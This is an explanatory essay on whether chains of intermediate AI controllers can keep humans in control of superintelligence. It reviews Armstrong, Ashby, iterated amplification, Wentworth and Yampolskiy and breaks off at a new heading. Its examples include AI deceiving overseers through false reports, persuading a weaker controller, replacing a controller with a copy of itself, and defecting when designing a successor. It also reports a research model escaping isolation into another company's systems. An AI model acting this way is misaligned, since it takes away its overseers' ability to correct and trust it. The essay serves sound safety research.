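# Can humans control more capable systems through chains of intermediate controllers?

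## What it means to control something through intermediaries

Chains of intermediate controllers are a proposal for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A person overseeing such a system alone would face plans too long to read and arguments too clever to check. Under the proposal, the person instead oversees AI 1, which is slightly more capable than the person. AI 1 oversees AI 2, which is slightly more capable than AI 1, and so on up to AI 10, a superintelligence whose work the person could not follow at all. Each overseer only has to handle a system slightly more capable than itself. Does the person control AI 10?

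The idea goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008), which proposed a "chain" of gradually lesser intelligences linking a powerful AI to humans. The AI and the chain would check at each step that this AI deserved trust. Armstrong admitted that it seems ridiculous for limited humans to guide a supremely intelligent machine, but argued that they can.

### Control and trust

A person controls an agent if they can get it to do what they want, and can stop it, even when it would prefer otherwise. This can be tested only when the two disagree. If AI 10 happens to want what the person wants, it will behave perfectly whether or not the person could have made it behave differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines losing control of a model as no longer being able to reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

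Trust is a justified expectation that an agent will act as wanted although it could do otherwise. A patient under anaesthetic trusts the surgeon but controls nothing, while a prison guard controls prisoners and may not trust them. Either trust or control can be a good enough reason to go ahead, but mistakes do more harm under trust, because a controller who has misjudged an agent's wishes can still stop the agent, and someone who relied on trust alone cannot.

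Armstrong's scheme was about trust from the start. In an undated abstract, Armstrong proposed an incremental approach that would reduce the "hard problem of friendliness", roughly that of surviving the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and doing well out of it, to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". Solving the easier problem might not also give humans control. In a post of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, with goals that match those of the people it serves, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

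A link consists of a controller and the next, more capable agent in the chain, which it is supposed to control. The person and AI 1 form a link, for example. Every AI between the person and AI 10 is an intermediate controller and belongs to two links. AI 3, for instance, takes orders from AI 2 and gives orders to AI 4. The capability gap of a link is how much more capable the controlled agent is than its controller. The example has ten links, each with a small gap, and the total gap between the person and AI 10 is the sum of all ten.

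### Chains that stay and chains that hand over

Suppose AI 10 is rebuilding a country's electricity grid, and the person at the bottom of the chain hears something about the work that sounds wrong and wants the work stopped. The person's options depend on which of two arrangements is in place.

In a standing chain, every controller stays in place, and orders and reports pass through all of them. For example, a person might tell AI 1, the first of ten AIs, to have the work stopped. AI 1 is only slightly more capable than the person, who can question it, check its records, and replace it if it delays. But AIs 1 through 9 must each relay the order, and AI 10 must obey it. If AI 6 withholds the order, the person finds out only if AI 5 notices and AIs 4 through 1 pass its report back. So the person has firm control over AI 1, but their control over AI 10 also depends on the other nine links.

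In a succession, each agent builds or approves the next and then hands over its role. AI 1 examined AI 2, found it acceptable and retired, and AI 2 did the same for AI 3. By the time the grid work begins, only AI 10 is running, so the person who wants the work to stop has to ask AI 10. The person could restart AI 1 from a saved copy, but AI 1's job was to judge a system one step above it, and AI 10 is nine steps above it. The person influenced the succession at the start by choosing AI 1 and telling it what to look for in AI 2, but that influence now lasts only to the extent that AI 10 is disposed to honour it.

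A standing chain is easily confused with a succession. In *AGI Chaining*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair summarises Armstrong's proposal. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a broad range of abilities like a person's.) The entry has gone through several wordings. One describes a standing chain, in which each AGI produces its successor and then stays at its own level so that it can go on communicating with its makers. It lists as a drawback the inefficiency of requiring consent from the bottom of the chain before the top may act. Another wording begins with a "seed" AI simple enough for people to understand, which improves a copy of itself, and that copy then does the same. This fits a succession at least as well, because the earlier systems need not keep any say once the later ones are running. An argument that works for one arrangement may be worthless for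 the other. Keeping every gap small, for instance, helps a standing chain for as long as it runs, but helps a succession only up to each handover.

Both arrangements are quite different from how people stop AI systems now. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the central system goes down. No other AI has to agree. Someone building a chain could keep a similar switch alongside it, and would have little reason not to. But the switch is useful against AI 10 only if AI 10 can neither bypass it nor talk people out of using it, and the case for a chain starts from the fear that a superintelligence could do both.

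### What a chain might carry

The example so far has mostly involved orders, which travel up the chain. A chain might also carry honest reports back down, and each system in it might design or approve the next. A chain can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

Each controller has to add detail to an order before passing it up, because the person can say "keep the hospitals supplied" but cannot put it in the terms AI 10 uses to plan a grid. By the time the order reaches AI 10, nine machines have interpreted what the person meant. The chain also has to carry orders that conflict with the top agent's goals, or it gives no control in the sense defined above.

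Reports get shorter as they pass down the chain to the person. AI 10's plan might run to a million pages, and the person will read one. A report is honest here if it keeps whatever the person would have objected to. That is hard because each controller must leave out nearly everything it hears, and AI 1 can include only what AI 2 reported to it. The person relies entirely on these reports to know when to give an order. If false reports convince them that nothing is wrong, they won't order a stop, even if the chain would pass the order on perfectly.

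Armstrong's scheme depends heavily on reports. The AI at the top would mainly work out the likely consequences of particular moral systems, and people would judge whether those consequences were acceptable. Armstrong argues that people are clueless at predicting what certain decisions will lead to but skilled at judging an outcome once they see it. This division of labour is sensible if the forecasts are true, but if they are false, people are approving a future that won't happen. Alex_Altair's list of ways the chain can fail accordingly ranks hidden failures as worse than open ones. If a chain openly refuses to let people shut it down, they are "in trouble" and can try to negotiate, but if it breaks invisibly, they are "probably doomed".

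Design and approval work differently because they happen at particular moments. AI 4 judges AI 5 before AI 5 starts work, and a wrong judgment affects every system above AI 5. An agent with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well until it had to design or approve a successor. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay on handing safety work over to AI, considers an AI simulation of a human expert that plans to do its six-month tasks safely and to defect once it is responsible for creating the next successor. A long clean record on ordinary tasks would be little evidence that such a system could be trusted with that responsibility.

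A standing chain needs someone to build or approve each controller, and then orders and reports have to keep flowing. In a succession, someone still builds or approves each controller, but few orders or reports flow once the handovers are over.

### More capable at what?

Capability varies by task, so calling one system "slightly more capable" than another wrongly suggests that all systems can be ranked on a single scale. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful ten-year-old would draw, because the game always ends in a draw when both players make the best moves. Even if the superintelligence were far better at planning and persuasion, it could not play the game any better than the child. It could win by talking the child into a bad move, but that win would come from its skill at persuasion.

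A capability gap between a controller and the agent it controls matters only for the tasks on which control depends. These include noticing what the controlled agent is doing, telling its true reports from false ones, resisting its arguments, and keeping the means to stop it. AI 5 could be far ahead of AI 4 in protein chemistry without weakening AI 4's control, unless AI 4 has to judge AI 5's chemistry. Conversely, an AI that is worse than its controller at mathematics, planning and general knowledge may still escape if it is better at finding holes in computer security.

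Chains are hard to build when systems have different strengths. If one system is better at persuasion and another at computer security, it isn't clear which should come next in the chain. Ordering models by overall capability could leave a controller much weaker than the system it oversees at a skill that matters for control.

*People must remain in control of the future*, a post by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company backs measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which it calls the "closest approximation of model IQ". A single score may be good enough for a rule that rival companies have to share, since all of them can compute it. But it is a poor guide to a particular link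 in a chain of controllers, because two models with the same score could differ a good deal in how well they mislead an overseer. OpenAI seems to recognize this problem, since Constantin also reports that the first threshold is to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is one of the tasks that control requires.

### Why the question is practical now

AI companies already use strong models to test the barriers that contain strong models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to release. During research, teams of OpenAI's models try to escape those barriers or reach the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the testing is continual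 and uses the company's strongest models. OpenAI tightened its rules after a research model broke out of isolation in July and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it says that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm. This is not a chain of controllers, because the testers are as strong as any model OpenAI has, so no weaker system is controlling a stronger one, and people can still halt a run themselves. But human control of the most capable models now depends partly on other models making an honest effort to find holes in the barriers. If a model found a hole and didn't report it, its overseers would be worse off than if they hadn't used it for testing.

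### Three positions

People disagree about what longer chains could achieve. Some hold that control can extend upward one step at a time, because each controller only has to manage a system slightly more capable than itself. Others hold that this fails, because AI 1's control over AI 2 does not by itself give the person control over AI 2, let alone over AI 10. A third view is that a chain can pass on trust, with each agent vouching for the next, but not control.

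## The case that control can be extended one step at a time

Armstrong wrote *Chaining God* in 2007 and announced it on a mailing list in March 2008, asking for comments and especially for help with the section on ways the paper could be wrong. *Chaining God* assumes that self-improving AI is possible, and that such machines will go far beyond what people can imagine but will have a basic understanding of humans and their language. Armstrong did not think that giving such a machine a single wish could make it safe, or that aiming for "coherent extrapolated volition" would be enough. Under that plan, an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then acts on it. Both plans depend almost entirely on one instruction given at the start, whereas a chain lets people go on steering.

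People steer through the division of labour described earlier, in which the AI forecasts and people judge. Suppose people are considering a rule that the AI should minimise suffering. They can't foresee everything that would follow, so they ask the AI at the top. It forecasts that within two generations most people would be under permanent sedation. People can tell at once that they don't want this, so they amend the rule and ask again. They can't tell whether the forecast is honest, but an AI just below the top might be able to, which is why the chain includes lesser AIs.

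Armstrong called the procedure political because the result depends on what people decide along the way and how. It is also imperfect, since it aims for a very good future that doesn't kill anyone off rather than the best one. But it should not fail catastrophically if the top AI turns out less intelligent than expected. In the abstract of a talk, Armstrong also described it as a framework to which people can easily add further precautions.

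### When a chain fails

Alex_Altair's summary of the proposal includes instructions for failures that people can see. If any AI in the chain claims to be untrustworthy, or something else claims that it is, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but then acts in an untrustworthy way. If chain after chain fails, or an AI at some level reports that the chain is slowing it down too much for further progress, people have at least gained some safe research. They can then stop or go ahead with an AI they can't trust.

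Scrapping the whole chain whenever it fails a check can leave fewer hidden faults than retraining the faulty AI, though it sounds more wasteful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new chains are sound, 45 per cent have a fault that the checks will catch, and 5 per cent have a fault that the checks will miss. If people scrap every chain that fails until they get one that passes, the chain they use will have a hidden fault about 9 per cent of the time. If they instead retrain each faulty chain until it passes, and retraining cures two-thirds of the faults but hides the rest, that figure rises to 20 per cent. Even 9 per cent is a terrible risk if a hidden fault means that everyone is "probably doomed".

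This approach is slow because every restart begins with an AI simple enough for people to understand, and people must hold back each later AI so that its maker can understand it. A developer who skipped these steps would probably reach superintelligence first, which is a problem for any chain whose builders have rivals. According to Alex_Altair, Armstrong also thought a chain was unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future, because it would learn only from the values people have now.

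### The argument in five premises

The general argument for chains is an induction. In mathematics, an induction proves that something is true of every whole number by proving that it is true of 1, and that whenever it is true of one number it is true of the next. Here, people control AI 1, and whenever they control one AI in the chain they also control the next. So they control AI 10, and would control AI 1,000 if anyone built it. To work outside mathematics, the argument needs five premises:

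1. People can control the first system.
2. Each step up in capability can be small enough for the controller below to manage.
3. Control carries through from link to link: if people control one AI, and that AI controls the next, then people control the next.
4. Errors do not build up along the chain.
5. A failing link shows itself in time for people to stop.

A mathematical proof would need only the first three, because each of its steps holds without exception, but a real link will hold only most of the time. If each link is 99 per cent reliable and links fail independently, a chain of ten holds about 90 per cent of the time and a chain of a hundred about 37 per cent, unless something repairs the errors or people notice them and stop.

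No proponent defends all five premises. Armstrong's design is strongest on premises 1, 2 and 5, since the first AI is simple, each improvement is limited, and people scrap any chain they catch misbehaving. It is weaker on premise 3, because what each AI passes down the chain is a judgement that the next one deserves trust. Others have defended the remaining premises, often without Armstrong's chain in mind.

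### How a limited regulator can build a larger one

One might object to premise 2 that dividing a huge gap into small steps doesn't make the people at the bottom any more capable. Half a century before Armstrong's paper, Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave a precise version of this objection and also a way round it. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.)

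Ashby's version begins with a game between D, a source of disturbances, and R, a regulator that tries to counteract them. D picks a row of the table below, then R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R's goal is to make it *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

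R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. But if R can no longer play γ, D can play 3 and R must accept *b* or *c*. If R can play only α, D decides the outcome every time.

The general rule is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different things that can happen. Provided that no outcome appears twice in the same column, R cannot make the number of different outcomes smaller than the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's moves. If D has nine moves and R has three, at least three different outcomes will occur however well R plays. When one measures variety in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

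V(outcomes) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures and distances must have a camera with at least twenty settings. The law is about how a table can be filled in, so no new machine could get round it. Ashby applied it to Hitler, whose control over Germany people commonly called total, and concluded that as a regulator Hitler had exactly one man-power. He said the future would have to test this claim, and that its chief virtue was to be "exact and uncompromising".

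A person overseeing AI 10 alone would be in Hitler's position or worse, because AI 10 can do far more different things than one person has responses for. But the law only limits what a regulator can do directly. Ashby pointed out that a regulator can also build a second regulator, whose capacity "is not bounded by that of" the first. Similarly, a crane driver can lift a load too heavy for a person by moving a lever that controls an engine.

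Ashby gave the example of a water bath whose temperature needs correcting up or down 100 times a day for a year. That is 36,500 choices between two options, or 36,500 bits. Someone could make every correction by hand, but if designing a thermostat takes choices worth about 1,000 bits, they could build one and get roughly 36 times as much regulation out as they put in. In another example, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't do it by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it by becoming mechanics and maintaining air conditioners. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be a third level of regulator, and Ashby saw no reason to stop at two levels. The extra regulation must have a source. In this example it comes partly from the factory that designed the conditioners and partly from the rooms themselves, since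 each conditioner measures its own room directly.

This answers the objection that small creatures can't regulate large things. But the mechanics succeed only if maintaining the conditioners takes less variety than adjusting two thousand rooms by hand. Likewise, a person can regulate AI 1 only if checking AI 1 is easier than doing its work.

The examples can't support premise 3, because an air conditioner has no preferences that could conflict with the mechanic's. Ashby showed that if a controller chooses the target and a perfect regulator does the work, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. But Ashby specified that the regulator must obey the controller, and whether a superintelligence would obey is the point in dispute. Another of Ashby's examples is even less reassuring. Genes cannot specify everything an animal will need to do, so in mammals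 they build simple regulators that develop into the brain, which regulates far better than the genes could have done directly. Human brains have since invented contraception, which prevents the reproduction that genes need to be passed on.

Ashby also offers some help with premise 4. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a message passed along a series of noisy lines need not get worse at each one. If a line has enough spare capacity, the sender can encode messages so that the share of errors left over is as close to zero as anyone likes, though this adds some delay. An order could therefore pass from the person through nine AIs to AI 10 with hardly any damage, as long as each AI corrects what it receives before passing it on. Reports coming down are harder to protect from errors, because each AI has to shorten them, which leaves less room for the repetition that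 catches errors. The theorem also covers only noise, so spare capacity won't recover an order that AI 6 withholds on purpose.

### Each generation helps with the next

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend premises 1 and 3 in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, disputes this figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

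Belrose and Pope start by comparing the control of AIs with the control of people. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI, which no parent or government can do with a human brain. They can test how it reacts to all kinds of bribes, threats and tricks, many of which would be risky to try on a person. Training changes an AI directly, whereas schools and propaganda influence the brain only crudely. Belrose and Pope infer that AIs are easier to control than people, and that methods for controlling AIs will also improve faster than methods for controlling people. They argue that each controllable generation can help control the next, so the process can apparently "continue indefinitely" and extend even to very capable systems.

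Belrose and Pope's picture is stronger than a standing chain, in which people depend on every AI in between. The older AIs "help", but people still have direct access to the inside of every generation. One dishonest AI in the middle would do less damage, because people could inspect the newer AIs themselves. The size of this advantage depends on whether people would understand what they saw, since access to every number inside a superintelligence is not much use to someone who can't tell which numbers make up a plan to escape.

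"Indefinitely" is harder to justify. An induction needs a reason why the step works at every level, and success with the generations so far doesn't provide one. Controlling an AI too weak to overpower its developers gives little evidence that they could control one strong enough to do so. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a commenter called this probably the biggest point of disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and asked whether they had any argument beyond a feeling that it should work "because of iterative design". Belrose replied that their arguments don't depend on future AI resembling today's language models, and apply to nearly any system that developers align by optimising it from the inside rather than by using incentives or well-chosen instructions. This widens the range of AIs that the argument covers, but doesn't explain why control over one generation should give control over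 the next.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even if future AIs think too fast for people to supervise directly, it will be easy to give them human values. Children learn these values within a few years, they reason, so the values can't be very complicated. If they are right, things may go well, but people would be trusting the AIs rather than controlling them.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, had already proposed a way for one generation of AI to help with the next. The method, iterated amplification, is meant to extend training from questions whose answers people can judge to questions whose answers they can't. It builds the answers to these harder questions out of answers to easier ones.

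1. An AI learns to answer simple questions roughly as a person would.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into simpler ones, gives those to copies of the AI, and combines the replies into an answer. Together, the person and the copies can do more than either could alone. This is the amplification.
3. Developers train the AI to produce the combined answer by itself, in one go. Other writers call this distillation.
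4. The person goes back to the second step with the improved AI and a still harder question.

Suppose a person wants to know whether a bridge is safe. They ask one copy of the AI about the traffic, another about the steel and a third about the ground under the piers, then combine the answers. After training, the AI can answer the bridge question directly. The person can now ask about a whole road network and treat each bridge as a single small question. If they use ten copies each time, then after three rounds one answer replaces a thousand of the original small ones, though nobody has looked at all thousand together.

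This is a good defence of premise 2. Each AI in training is only slightly better than the one before it, and its overseer is a person with a team of helpers. An improved AI replaces the last one, so the arrangement is closer to a succession than to a chain whose members all stay in place. The person remains the overseer, at least at first. But to save human effort, Christiano and colleagues trained a model to imitate how the person splits and combines questions, and the more of that work the model takes over, the smaller the person's part in oversight becomes.

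They tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, with a computer program standing in for the person. One task was to apply a shuffling rule to a number many times over. For long runs, the program never gave the AI the final answer and could only show it how to split the run into two shorter ones. The AI still learned the task, although it needed somewhat more training than an AI that got the correct answers. So the bootstrapping works when someone knows how to split the problem and the AI has nothing to gain from a wrong answer, but people who want to oversee a superintelligence can't count on either condition.

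Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, evaluates iterated amplification and ten other schemes partly on outer and inner alignment. A scheme is outer aligned if the goal developers train towards is good, and inner aligned if the resulting AI adopts that goal. Hubinger observes that earlier work had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. Amplification is mainly a way to get a good training goal. An AI could match the overseer's answers perfectly in training and still have a different goal, in which case premise 3 would fail even though every answer had been right.

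Hubinger also asks whether each scheme is competitive in training cost and performance. A safe method that produces weak AI would not help much, because other developers would use something stronger.

### Can long thinking be split up?

Amplification might be weak in this way. In a common version, many copies of an AI, each able to work for three months, together do what would take one expert six months. But some work can't be divided among them. If a worker has to scramble a number a million times, each time starting from the previous result, a second worker can't start at the halfway point, because nobody knows the halfway number yet. Computer scientists believe many calculations are like this, and that no realistic number of parallel helpers would speed them up much.

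The copies could instead work one after another, each leaving notes for the next. Each copy can then pass on only what fits in its notes, and some of the best thinking may be hard for people to write down. Making the pieces tiny avoids even this problem. If each helper does the work of a single logic gate, a large enough team can calculate anything a computer can. But then we learn nothing about the whole team from knowing that every helper is harmless, just as we can't tell what a program does by checking that each transistor works.

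Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people. In its relay programming experiments, each programmer worked on a problem for about ten minutes and then left it, with notes, for someone new. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an Ought experiment in which participants judged short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They still caught some bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step somewhere. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. A thousand small questions about a road network would involve far more steps, and critics have concluded that the whole approach doesn't work.

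That goes too far, I think most defenders would answer, since Ought tested only half of the method.

The participants did not improve between rounds, but in amplification the AI does, because it trains on the combined answers. One helper can then do in a single step what took a team in the previous round. In the shuffling task, a long run became manageable once the AI had learned to do half of it in one step. This training helps only where there is a pattern to learn, and a good scrambling rule has none. Copies of an AI could also read a predecessor's long notes in seconds, which a programmer with ten minutes cannot do.

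Defenders expect the overseers to look for errors that build up from round to round. A varied population of AIs would tend to make different mistakes, so each AI could notice and repair the others' errors. This is the most direct defence of premise 4 that anyone has given for AI, and it depends on the mistakes being different.

Other defenders aren't very worried about amplification failing, because they meant it only as an illustration. They expect people to train the first AIs smarter than themselves mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and those AIs to train their successors the same way until the AIs find a better method. People would then need to get only the first generation right. This avoids the problem of splitting up long thinking, but it makes the case depend almost entirely on premise 1. It also assumes that an AI that does well on tasks people can check will be just as honest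 about the ones they can't, such as judging whether its successor is safe.

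## The case that such a chain breaks

Premise 3 of the argument for chains, that control carries through from link to link, would make control transitive: if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "can usually beat at chess" isn't. Ann may usually beat Bob, and Bob may usually beat Cat, while Cat plays in a style that Ann can't handle. Control turns out to be more like the chess example, so it can fail to carry through a chain even when each controller controls the next.

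Suppose A, the trustee of a pension fund, controls an AI called B, and B controls a more capable AI called C, which invests the fund's money. A doesn't want the fund to profit from weapons.

A may be unable to state the order that C needs. Suppose C manages an investment fund and A says "no weapons". B turns this into a list of two hundred banned companies, and C follows the list. But C also buys contracts whose value depends on thousands of loans, including some to missile factories. A would have forbidden these contracts but has never heard of them, and B didn't think of them. The fund therefore profits from weapons even though A controls B and B controls C.

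C may also persuade B. For example, C might argue that a maker of missile parts is acceptable because most of its customers are airlines, and B, being less capable, might miss the flaw in the argument. B could still stop C but sees no reason to, and A doesn't order it to because A never hears about the purchase. C could also break into B's computer and replace B with a copy of itself that answers A in B's usual manner. A would then unknowingly rely on that copy for reports about C.

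C may also influence A directly. For example, it publishes articles under a false name, arguing that arms makers keep the peace. A reads them, changes sides and lifts the ban. B passes on the new order and C obeys it. Every order has passed along the chain correctly, but C chose what the new order would be.

So premise 3 is false as a general rule, though control may still carry through in particular cases. If A's order is simply to stop, B has nothing to translate. If C can't reach anyone except by answering B's questions, it has fewer chances to mislead people. But builders have to secure these conditions in addition to control over each link. A chain of one person and ten AIs contains 55 pairs, and only ten are links. Each of the other 45 is a route by which the more capable member might influence the less capable one without the controllers in between noticing.

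Individual links in the chain may also fail. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is deciding whether to switch on a more powerful AI. The new AI would put everything into gaining power and return nothing to the paperclip AI, which therefore faces the same control problem as a human would. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would leave the new AI off. This is reassuring about runaway AI, but it counts against premise 2, because the problem arises even if the new AI is only slightly more powerful than its maker. However, the model assumes that the two AIs have different interests, which the builders of a chain would try hard to avoid.

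### Godzilla and the policeman

John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), a LessWrong post, takes its title from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens. Mickens wrote that using software to catch hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan, which would not help Tokyo. Wentworth applies the comparison to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate each other, or a somewhat trustworthy AI helps design the next.

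Researchers already discuss ways these plans might fail, such as one AI becoming much stronger than the other, or the two reaching an agreement that is bad for people. Wentworth worries that such lists make people think the plan would work if they dealt with every item. He compares this to a mayor of Tokyo whose researchers have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. The mayor should still refuse, because something nobody thought of will go wrong and leave one or two monsters loose in the city.

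Wentworth calls these plans brittle, meaning that people can't recover once anything goes wrong. People use an AI overseer because they can't see the problems themselves, so they won't see what the overseer misses. And if they had a better way to detect bad goals in a new AI, they would already have used it on the AI that built it. This challenges premise 5, that a failing link becomes apparent in time. One commenter disputed the point about detecting bad goals, replying that the older AI could be well-meaning but not very capable and the newer one capable and hostile, so the same test might rightly pass the first and still catch the second.

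Another commenter disagreed with Wentworth's starting point and thought a sensible plan would begin with an ordinary Tokyo policeman, whom people can understand, and use one or more such policemen to produce a slightly more powerful one. If each policeman does what the previous one wants, the series ends with a super-policeman who still does what people want. The series could also stop halfway, if a policeman who is still loyal reports that the next one "would really be a Godzilla". The commenter took no position on whether anyone could carry out the first step or the later ones.

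The answer was to imagine a hundred creatures on a smooth spectrum from policeman to Godzilla, each trying to keep the next in check, while the mayor tries to direct Godzilla through the policeman. It sarcastically described the hundred levels as the work of someone who found the original plan "WAY too simple and robust" and wanted to make sure that something went wrong. The counter-reply was to imagine more chains, often interlinked. Some links would break, but people could survive the failure of a single link, much as Tokyo survives having some corrupt police officers.

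Interlinking defends premise 4 well against scattered errors, but poorly against a weakness that every controller has. Some invented numbers show the difference. The earlier chain of a hundred links, each 99 per cent reliable, held about 37 per cent of the time. If each level instead has three controllers, any two of which can outvote the third, and they fail independently, all hundred levels hold about 97 per cent of the time. If all three share half of each controller's failures, the figure drops to about 60 per cent. Corrupt officers are tolerable in Tokyo partly because most of their colleagues aren't corrupt in the same way at the same time. One commenter recalled, with low confidence in the lesson, that in the films Mecha-Godzilla was built around a Godzilla skeleton and so turned on humanity too.

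A commenter also raised the possibility that people could benefit from rivalry among the monsters, since weaker parties often do better when stronger ones compete for their support. The commenter's examples were that politicians who face elections prevent famines and that small states get better treatment when several superpowers want their allegiance. Someone replied that people would be like a fly buzzing around a fight between Godzillas, and that their help would be worth less than the trouble of not stepping on them. For a chain, this means that people could play controllers off against each other only near the bottom, where the controllers still need something from them.

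### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Several commenters pointed out that what Mickens was joking about works. One worked for a company whose storage products keep extra information alongside the data so that software can detect and repair corruption from faulty disks. Error correction has become so good that each new generation of storage uses hardware with higher error rates. Engineers can also calculate how often such a system will lose data if they know how often parts fail, how long repairs take and how many failures the system can survive at once. The calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently.

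The same commenter proposed a weaker and safer overseer. AI 1 watches AI 2 and can only send a single bit, which determines whether AI 2 is shut down. If AI 1 misses something, people are no worse off than they would have been without AI 1, unless its presence has made them reckless. But the commenter saw a serious danger in retraining AI 2 after each shutdown, because this may only teach it to evade AI 1.

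Wentworth replied that storage rests on the work of Shannon and Richard Hamming, a pioneer of error-correcting codes. Their mathematics gives exact guarantees, for example that a certain code will correct any one wrong bit and detect any two. Nobody has a theory like that for the goals of an AI. Wentworth would be far more hopeful about plans in which AIs oversee other AIs if there were one. Adding safeguards doesn't always help either, because a safeguard can itself make failure more likely.

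An engineer in the thread argued that if one AI fails on a tenth of its tasks, and a second AI misses a tenth of those failures, only one task in a hundred ends in an uncaught failure. The engineer added that a simple checker can be more reliable than the complicated system it checks. Another commenter answered that this reasoning belongs to safety engineering, where faults are mostly random. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, can reveal accidental damage but not tampering by an attacker who computes a new checksum to match the changed file. A hostile AI would likewise search for the very combination of failures that the engineer had calculated to be rare. Someone else thought that the forum exaggerates how hard security is, partly because people forget the attacks that never happened.

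A former Google employee came closest to settling the matter. Google builds dependable services out of thousands of ordinary machines that check one another, and the employee thought engineers could train Godzilla (the weaker system) to beat Mega-Godzilla (the stronger one) reliably, but not the first time, because a new system always fails in ways nobody foresaw. Google can fix those failures and try again, but the first failure to control a superintelligence might leave nobody able to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, made the same qualification about a well-known list of reasons for pessimism. *The Control Problem* quotes him as claiming that people are not on course to solve these problems in time "on the first critical try", not that a solution is impossible in principle.

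Wentworth ended up with a narrower position than the post suggests. Wentworth mainly objected to plans in which one AI saving people from another is the primary source of safety, and put most of Hubinger's eleven proposals in that category. If people understood the AIs well enough, a Godzilla plan might have a decent chance, but so would a plan without Godzilla, because most of the safety would come from the understanding. So Wentworth's argument shows that relying on a chain is dangerous, but a chain could still be a useful addition to something better.

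### Yampolskiy's argument for impossibility

Yampolskiy (2022) goes much further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* and argues that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible without giving up safety. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, and Yampolskiy found no proof that the control problem is. The paper concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, which is consistent with premise 1 if the first system is simple enough.

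Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order at all, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

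The argument against explicit control relies on a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" can't carry it out, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. Delegated control fails because the AI makes all the decisions. The two types of control between these trade control against safety and guarantee neither, and partial safety isn't good enough when everyone's survival is at stake.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" proves very little. It applies to a well-behaved dog as much as to a superintelligence, and nobody thinks a dog's owner loses control by giving a senseless order. Control means getting what one wants, and "Disobey!" doesn't express a want that anything could satisfy. A commenter on *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a forum post with a nearly identical argument, fairly complained that it deals poorly with two extremes and then dismisses everything between them.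 Yampolskiy shows that perfect control with complete certainty can't be achieved, which is also true of cars and power stations. The paradox doesn't address how much risk would remain under the best achievable control.

Two of Yampolskiy's other points are stronger objections to chains. One concerns plans to have an AI act on what people would want if they were wiser. Suppose the AI works out what today's people, H0, would become after ten million steps of improvement. The people at each stage might welcome the next step, but the AI would then be serving the wishes of H10,000,000, which today's people might hate. A succession of AIs could drift in the same way. The last AI could be unacceptable to the person who started the series, even if every handover was acceptable to the AI making it.

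The other point comes from Ashby, whom Yampolskiy quotes. A regulator that detects disturbances only through its own errors can never be perfect. A simple thermostat, for example, can't act until the room is already a little too cold. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would get no information about what to correct. A chain that people scrap and rebuild after each visible failure works the same way. This is fine while failures are small, but premise 5 requires every failure to be small enough to learn from.

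### Conflict and speed

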